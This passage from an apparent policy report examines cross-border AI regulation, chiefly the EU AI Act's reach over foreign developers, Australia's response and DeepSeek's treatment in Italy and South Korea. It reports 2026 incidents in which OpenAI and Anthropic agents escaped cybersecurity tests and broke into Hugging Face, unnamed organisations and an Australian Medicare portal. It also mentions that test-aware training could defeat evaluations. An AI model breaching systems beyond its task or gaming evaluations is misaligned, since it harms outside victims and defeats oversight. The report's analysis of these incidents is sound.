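In June, the United States switched off a model everywhere within hours, which no other country could have done. It could do this because the developer was within its reach, and for the same reason it could decide which foreign inspectors saw the model. Compulsory testing in Britain would only partly change this. Parliament could require developers to submit their models to AISI before selling them in Britain. But if American law forbade a company to share a model abroad, the company would almost certainly comply and stay out of the British market, because the US government could reach its offices, staff and weights. This would keep an untested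 product from British customers, but British inspectors still could not examine a model that someone elsewhere might use to attack British computers.

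## The EU AI Act: regulating foreign developers through access to the market

The European Union has a legal right to examine models on sale in Europe, whereas Britain's inspectors can examine an American model before release only if its developer and, in practice, the US government agree. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines. Few of the leading developers are European, so the EU regulates them mainly as a market country.

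### Which models the Act covers

The EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, even free of charge.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company can do this through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), wherever the servers are. The Commission also counts some models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that never sold its best model but used it to decide which European accounts to suspend might come under the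 Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the Commission's reading is right. The Act exempts most research and testing before release.

A developer can also choose to stay out of the EU market. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, if a developer supplies a model to a business that builds it into a product for Europeans, the developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded that market.

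The Act gives the EU much less power over a model that causes harm in Europe but was never offered there. Suppose an AI agent built on such a model breaks into the computer network of a hospital in Lyon. The model's developer would probably have no duty under the Act to assess the model's risks or report the break-in. Article 2 covers foreign AI systems when someone in the EU uses their output, but a system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and this clause does not mention models.

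### From training plan to release

Suppose a company in San Francisco plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sell it in Europe. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The company's model would use five times that amount of computing, but only half the amount needed to come under California's SB 53.

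*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes, so the notice may be due before training ends or even begins. The EU can therefore learn about a model while only the home and host countries have direct power over it.

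The company may argue that its model is an exception because it is less capable than expected from its training. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. It must publish a list of the models classed as systemic risks.

Before release, the company prepares technical documents on the model's design, training data, computing and energy use. It must give them on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Businesses that build on the model get separate documents about its abilities and limits. The company also needs a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data and a representative in the EU.

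Because its model poses a systemic risk, the company must also test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards. It has to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights would not exempt it from any of these duties.

A customer that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, which here is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Few customers could afford that, so nearly all the responsibility for the model stays with the developer in San Francisco.

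The Act describes most of these duties in general terms. In July 2025, the Commission published a more detailed voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts. A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. Any other company must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Signatories to the code of practice must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they release the model, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They don't need the office's approval, so the report is closer to a registration than to an aircraft's type certificate. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the code's deadlines for reporting incidents. A company must make its first report within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, then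 send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

Companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply with the Act, until 2 August 2027.

### What the Commission can demand from California

The Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

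A company can send files from San Francisco as easily as from Paris in response to a request like this, but it also chooses which files to send. The Commission can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer, but officials first have to discover the problem, and the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not let them search a developer's offices. Insiders may help them. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has set up a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for businesses that build on these models.

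If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* of the Act lets it request access through an API or by other means, including access to source code. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* described what this could involve. Evaluators may get the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' work, because a developer could otherwise study the tests and train its next model to pass them.

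On paper, this is at least as much access as METR has at Anthropic, and the company cannot refuse it without risking a fine. In practice, evaluators in Brussels would have to work remotely on American servers or obtain a copy of the weights, which a developer would be very reluctant to send. The US government could forbid either. Howard Lutnick's order in June barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, even remotely. Under a similar order, a developer could not obey both governments. The Commission could fine the company or close the market to it, but neither penalty would get the model evaluated.

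The Commission may also struggle to find evaluators. It can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but it could rule out some of the best-qualified groups, since METR and Apollo Research currently work inside the companies they would be evaluating.

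Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can then ask a company to correct a breach of its duties or to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. It can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often offer to change their behaviour to get the Commission to end an investigation.

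People outside Europe may benefit from such changes, depending on how the company makes them. If it retrains the model to refuse dangerous requests, customers in Kenya and Brazil will probably get the safer version too, whereas a filter applied only to European accounts doesn't make people elsewhere safer.

Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company could block European customers within hours, but the model would keep running for everyone else, and a criminal outside Europe could still use it to attack a computer in Lyon. The Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage.

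Finally, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access or failing to make a requested change. The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

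The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may reduce or increase it. The Commission can collect the fine if the company has a subsidiary or bank account in Europe. Otherwise, payment depends on whether the company wants to keep its European customers.

### Ireland and the choice of regulator

The EU has had its own trouble with companies choosing their regulator. Under its main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Google, Meta and many other American technology companies run their European business from Dublin, so the Irish authority leads many of the most important cases.

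Critics have long accused Ireland of regulating technology companies slowly and leniently. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how Ireland presented itself as a low-tax, lightly regulated base in the EU. Technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave the government a reason to please them, while some of the resulting harm fell on other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with incentives of their own. Countries with open shipping registries have similar reasons to regulate shipowners lightly.

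Under the GDPR, other national authorities can object to a lead authority's draft decision if they think it is too lenient, and a board that represents all of them settles the dispute. In December 2020, for example, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, and the board told Ireland to reconsider. The case ended in 2021, after nearly three years, with a fine of €225 million.

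Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models cannot choose their regulator by choosing where in the EU to set up. The Commission supervises every provider itself, so a developer that moved from Dublin to Luxembourg would keep the same supervisor. A 2026 amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office authority over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The Commission had argued that central oversight would make supervision less fragmented for developers. Christoph thinks central oversight also avoids the delays of data protection cases.

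A drawback of central oversight is that no second European regulator can step in if the Commission is too lenient or too busy. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request information from a developer for them, but they can't overrule the Commission as the data protection board overruled Ireland's regulator.

National authorities still supervise most other AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing, calls this arrangement a hybrid (Marcelin, 2026). Many governments were slow to prepare for it. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their contact point was, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese-language news report (高, 2026). A company selling an AI recruitment tool could therefore face an experienced regulator in one country and almost no supervision in another.

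### Certification bodies outside the EU

The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Providers must check that these systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. They can often do this themselves, but some systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved.

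The European Commission's *Article 39* allows organisations outside the EU to do this work if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the standards for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The reason is partly trade law. The Act's preamble, excerpted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, refers to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

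Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Toronto could certify a Canadian company's medical software for sale in Germany. The software would still have to meet the EU's requirements, but a second laboratory would not have to repeat the tests. The EU would trust the laboratory's competence without having to decide whether Canadian AI law was good enough. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires more, because countries must accept certificates that other governments issue under their own rules.

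Nobody knows yet how well article 39 will work, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article has no effect on frontier models, since the Act does not require a certificate for them.

### Do EU rules spread worldwide?

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries without a treaty. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules.

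They argued that the de facto effect depends on several conditions:

- The EU market is valuable enough to developers that they will accept its rules.
- The EU's rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce them.
- Customers and companies will not respond by moving their business out of the EU.
- Running a separate version for Europe costs more than following the EU's rules everywhere.

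Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both effects for parts of the Act, and thought the de facto effect was especially likely for high-risk systems from large American technology companies. They wrote before ChatGPT came out, and the Commission's original draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so their forecast was mostly about products other than those models.

Some duties are harder than others to meet only in a European version of a frontier model. A company can't secure its weights against theft for Europeans alone, and anyone can read the summary of its training data once it is published. But it can easily give European accounts different filters or features, or a later release date.

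Most of the leading American developers have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

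These signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Several companies had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so signing may have changed little. The companies also had a practical reason to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Better evidence would be a costly safety practice that a developer adopted worldwide only after the EU required it.

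Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023, and launched it there in July after discussions with the Irish data protection authority. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe because regulation there was unpredictable. These cases show that developers can treat Europe separately when they want to, but we can learn little from them about the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply and the main concern was data protection.

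Other governments have passed similar laws, though it is hard to say how much they took from the EU. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the code with six American state bills and two voluntary frameworks. Under all of them, developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The EU's rules cover more models and a wider range of harms, including violations of people's rights and damage to the environment, which California and New York left out.

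CSIS also found that the stricter American bills failed, while the ones that became law resembled what companies were already doing. European and American rules may therefore be similar because both drew on the same industry practice, so the similarity doesn't show that one influenced the other. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code's safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide, and that may still happen.

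Lancieri and colleagues predict that neither the EU nor the United States will manage to impose its AI rules on the world, because governments have too much at stake to let a foreign power set them. They expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation. They also point out that companies can avoid some rules by moving part of their work abroad. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then let Europeans search them. A developer could avoid rules about training in the same way, but it can't escape a safety requirement that applies to the model it sells in Europe.

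On this evidence, the EU has probably made some safety practices more formal and harder for companies to abandon, but it has not persuaded other governments to adopt its broad view of which AI risks to regulate.

### American pressure and a small staff

The Trump administration has opposed the EU's approach from early on. When the first companies signed the code in August 2025, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

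The Commission's new powers over AI models took effect within days of that threat. Researchers and campaign groups urged it to use them firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission fined Google despite earlier American criticism, so it is willing to take some political risk. But officials must also consider that a large fine on an AI developer could bring tariffs on European industries unrelated to AI.

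The Commission also has few people for the work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though the AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. By comparison, METR has six people at Anthropic alone, and critics doubt that six are enough to audit one company. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Christoph.

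Christoph thinks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the best guide to what happens next. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, although the team was larger and had experience from competition cases. Christoph believes the investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously.

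The only action the Commission has so far confirmed under the AI Act is requesting information, including from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal cases against both companies in December or January.

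## AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026

The planned EU cases are about AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' computers. At least one of the models had never been on sale, and OpenAI says it never meant to release that model. A market country's rules usually start to apply when a developer offers a model to customers there, so they may not cover a model that does damage before anyone can buy it.

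### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that it had detected an AI agent's break-in to part of its network (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not yet know whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They had also got into four accounts on other online services.

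The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, which it does not name. The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of one organisation's data. In another, the model got into a security company that it had not targeted and had no prior information about. Two of the three models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were commercial, and the third was for internal research. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

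OpenAI also searched its records and found that, during an internal evaluation, an agent researching public spending on medicine had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

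The dates below come from the companies' statements, Hardwareluxx's German news report *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Victim | Break-in | Developer found it | Victim learned of it | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 9 July | By 21 July | Detected it without help | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
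| Three organisations entered by Claude models | April at the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Canberra time | By 12 August | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September | 24 September |

Both companies told the European Commission about the July disclosures before the disclosures became public, The Indian Express reported, citing Commission officials. The Australian government received no such warning about a break-in at one of its agencies.

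### The EU AI Act's exemptions for research

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so the Commission has some authority over them. The dispute is whether their duties under the AI Act extended to these tests. Under article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to an AI system once its provider places it on the EU market or puts it into service. For a general-purpose model, the article lists only placing it on the market.

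Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before either step. A test of a new model's hacking abilities looks like a clear example. Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is certainly acting in the real world. But the developers could reply that this exception is meant for planned trials, and that they had intended to keep their agents isolated.

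Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI's research prototype is the strongest candidate for this exemption. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), published seven months before the first disclosures, interprets the exemption narrowly, as covering science but not research aimed at a product. On this reading, a model built only to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but one that helped a company improve its next commercial model would not. The prototype might therefore not be exempt even though OpenAI decided never to sell it, because the company may have used it to develop something it did plan to sell.

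Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret the articles, says the duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. These duties do not apply if the company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Most tests would be exempt. A test in which an agent opened files about real people might not be, even if the developer had meant to keep the test internal.

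The phrase "putting into service" gives the Commission another possible route. The Act's definition includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". In Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Apollo's full legal analysis, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company that gives its staff an AI system to work with has put that system into service, even if no customer ever uses it.
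2. Frontier models used inside a company are usually part of such a system, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work.
3. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once the company has built it into a system and put that system into service.
4. The Act therefore covers most internal deployment of frontier models, unless the sole purpose is scientific research.

This would close a large gap. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. But Pistillo accepts that nobody knows how courts will interpret "in the Union". The argument is fairly strong if a developer's engineers in Dublin use an internal coding agent, but it needs some other connection with Europe if all the users are in San Francisco. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, but a European company attacked by an agent can hardly be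 said to use that agent's output.

Even if Apollo is right about internal deployment, the escapes may still be exempt. Apollo accepts that article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a company starts using a model internally, and companies often test for dangerous abilities at that stage. Whether an escape is exempt could therefore depend on whether staff had already begun using the model for other work.

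### The Commission's argument from harm

Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian news site. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

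Covering every AI model that causes harm in Europe makes sense as policy, because a European victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. International law would allow the EU to legislate on the basis of that harm. But the AI Act's text refers to placing AI on the market or putting it into service, and it has no general clause about models that cause harm in Europe.

If the official's view means that the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, the developer had no duty under it to secure the test beforehand. The Commission could perhaps punish a company for failing to contain or report the escape, but not for the weak isolation that allowed it.

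The Commission has a better argument about the commercial models. A company that sells a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. Pistillo notes that this includes development before release, and that the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, says so explicitly. Careless testing of GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.7 could therefore be a breach even if it harmed no Europeans. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

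The companies could still rely on article 2(8), and the argument gives little support for covering a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. They could also object that the escapes happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties had applied to new models for a year by then, so the objection might reduce the penalty without ending the case.

### Three gaps in the rules for internal AI

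This problem also exists outside Europe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's rules with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and finds three gaps.

First, the scope of these laws is unclear. California's and New York's laws mention internal use, but neither defines important terms such as "extensively". The proposed federal law would let officials request a developer's code, data and weights, but would penalise companies only over systems they release.

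Second, the rules are better suited to products that change at fixed intervals. A company can alter an internal model every day, with no launch date to prompt a new risk assessment. The EU's code requires a reassessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. Companies also often switch off safeguards during testing to find out what a model can do. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped were running without the usual filters, so an assessment of the version customers use would have underestimated the danger.

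The third gap is that a regulator may not know enough about an internal model to ask the right questions. Customers can complain about a released product, and researchers and journalists can test it, but nobody outside the company can do either with an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

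The 2026 escapes suggest that the information gap is even wider than described, because the developers didn't know what had happened either. Anthropic learned in July about a break-in from April. A duty to report incidents would have made no difference during those months, but a duty to monitor tests as they ran might have.

### The EU asks for information

The AI Office's first formal requests, in August, were about developers' general safety practices. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the office then asked the two companies about the escapes because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

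Accounts differ on when it did so. Bloomberg's sources say October, but Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that specific questions about the incidents were sent on 6 November, according to ECO's Portuguese report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both dates could be right if the office wrote more than once.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires, but that officials still wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

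The EU has the strongest legal powers of any market country, but it was still trying to count the incidents more than three months after the first disclosure. It may yet get good answers, since it can fine a company for misleading ones. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings.

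### Australia hears 83 days late

OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the government.

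OpenAI said it had spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable, but that is a long time to wait before telling an agency that its server has a security flaw that other attackers might also find. Anthropic took three days to send its notices.

The other 54 days of the delay came before OpenAI had documented the break-in. A strict reporting deadline would not have shortened that period, because such deadlines normally start at discovery. Services Australia also failed to detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that investigators would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

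On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers went further and promised a new AI safety regulator. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), officials say the regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

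The government has not said how quickly companies would have to report. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This gives developers a reason to come forward, but it could also reduce the penalties for a careless company. Ministers initially hoped to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

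The planned duties are a response to an incident during testing, so they will need to cover models that are not on sale. If the final law applies only to products available in Australia, it will have the same weakness as the EU's.

### American investigations

US authorities have the most direct access to both companies, but they are mostly relying on general laws, as in California's suit against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission has issued subpoenas in its own inquiry. It usually protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need to show that a particular model was on sale. It may find consumer law harder to apply, however, because the known victims are organisations, one of which belongs to a foreign government.

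SB 53's incident reports add little. The Medicare break-in injured nobody, so it probably falls outside the law's definition of an incident, as the Hugging Face attack did. Even a prompt report would have gone confidentially to a California office that has no duty to warn the Australian government.

A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. If a developer noticed an escape in time, such a rule could limit the damage anywhere in the world.

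### What an affected country can do alone

An affected country can examine its own victims' computers and may learn a good deal from them. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent, but it needed OpenAI to say whose models were involved. Few hospitals or small agencies could do the same. Anthropic's announcement did not identify the three victims, so a government could not tell from it whether any of them was in its country.

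Early findings may also be incomplete. Marles said in September that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared normal. Information Age later reported in a timeline that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Investigators could probably settle such questions faster with the developer's records of the agent's reasoning and actions than with the logs of every website it visited, but the developer's records are in its home country or wherever it stores them.

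Criminal law gives an affected country a clear claim to jurisdiction, because the break-in happened on a computer within its borders. It is harder to find someone who committed the crime. Australia bans computer intrusion, but such offences usually require a person who meant to get in or knew they had no permission. OpenAI's engineers had asked for research on medical spending, and a court can't convict the agent. Government sources told Australia's ABC in September that OpenAI had probably not broken the law.

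The review proposes a "failure to prevent" offence. Prosecutors would have to show that a company was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. They would not need to prove that anyone intended the break-in, but they would still need evidence of what precautions the company took, and most of it would be in California.

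Australia could seek evidence from OpenAI through mutual legal assistance, in which one government collects evidence for another's criminal case, usually under a treaty. American authorities would decide whether to help and could then use their own courts to compel OpenAI to provide it. Requests can take many months, and countries often refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under their own law. The Medicare case did not reach that stage. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

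A country has a stronger claim when its people are harmed in a serious accident involving a foreign ship, because a treaty requires the country where the ship is registered to hold an inquiry. No comparable treaty requires the United States to investigate an AI escape that harms Australians, or to share what it finds.

Australia also has advantages that many affected countries lack. Its prime minister could complain to Altman directly, and OpenAI wants to keep its Australian customers. Those customers make Australia a market country as well as an affected one, so OpenAI would find it hard to ignore a fine from the new Australian regulator. A country where OpenAI sold nothing could pass the same law but would have little means of making the company pay.

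## DeepSeek: regulating a developer with no local office

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Within days its free chatbot app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. The company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees. It had customers in Europe and South Korea but no office in either, so regulators there had nobody local to question.

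### What China checks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require a company to assess a service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion, a category that covers most public chatbots.

A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company checks a sample of its training data for illegal content, then tests the model's answers against 31 risks, including attacks on socialist values, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. None of these thresholds measures whether the model could help someone break into a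 computer or make a weapon.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that offered a chatbot only in Europe would not have to file it, and the Measures do not require a company to file just for publishing weights. A business that builds a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights must file its own service. DeepSeek also serves Chinese customers, so Chinese officials have some authority over its chatbot, but the tests are designed to protect people in China and the state from unwanted content.

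A November 2025 test by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is consistent with this. CAISI put politically sensitive questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English. Results from one model aren't enough to show that the filing rules caused the difference.

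Foreign regulators learn little from China's oversight. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that a 2025 regulation requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The developer Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. The company later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases.

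Developers take some precautions voluntarily. In August 2026 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was very good at hacking (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

### Italy orders a block

The consumer group Altroconsumo complained about DeepSeek to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 28 January 2025, the Garante wrote to the two companies behind the service to ask what personal data they collected, what they trained the model on and whether they kept the data in China. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to D'Ottavio in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*.

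DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

The Garante found that the app had indeed gone, but that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and earlier customers could still log in. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) relies on article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR, which covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. The authority found that DeepSeek had:

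- failed to cooperate with its questions
- published a privacy policy only in English, without a clear legal basis for each use of data
- stored data in China in breach of the GDPR's security rules
- appointed no representative in the EU.

Anyone who disobeys the order risks criminal penalties and fines. But the order is addressed only to the two companies, both in China, and does not tell Italian internet providers to block the website. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the order was still in force a year later, when DeepSeek was still operating in the rest of the world.

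Italy had more success with OpenAI in 2023 than with DeepSeek. The Garante temporarily blocked ChatGPT that March, and OpenAI got the block lifted within weeks by rewriting its privacy notices and letting people opt out of having their data used for training. OpenAI had no EU office then either, though it had appointed a representative. The two cases suggest that a company's wish to stay in the market matters more than whether it has a local office.

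### South Korea negotiates

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent its first questions on 31 January 2025, by email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. DeepSeek admitted that it had not considered Korean privacy law when it launched worldwide. In mid-February it agreed to suspend new downloads while the commission investigated. People who already had the app could keep using it.

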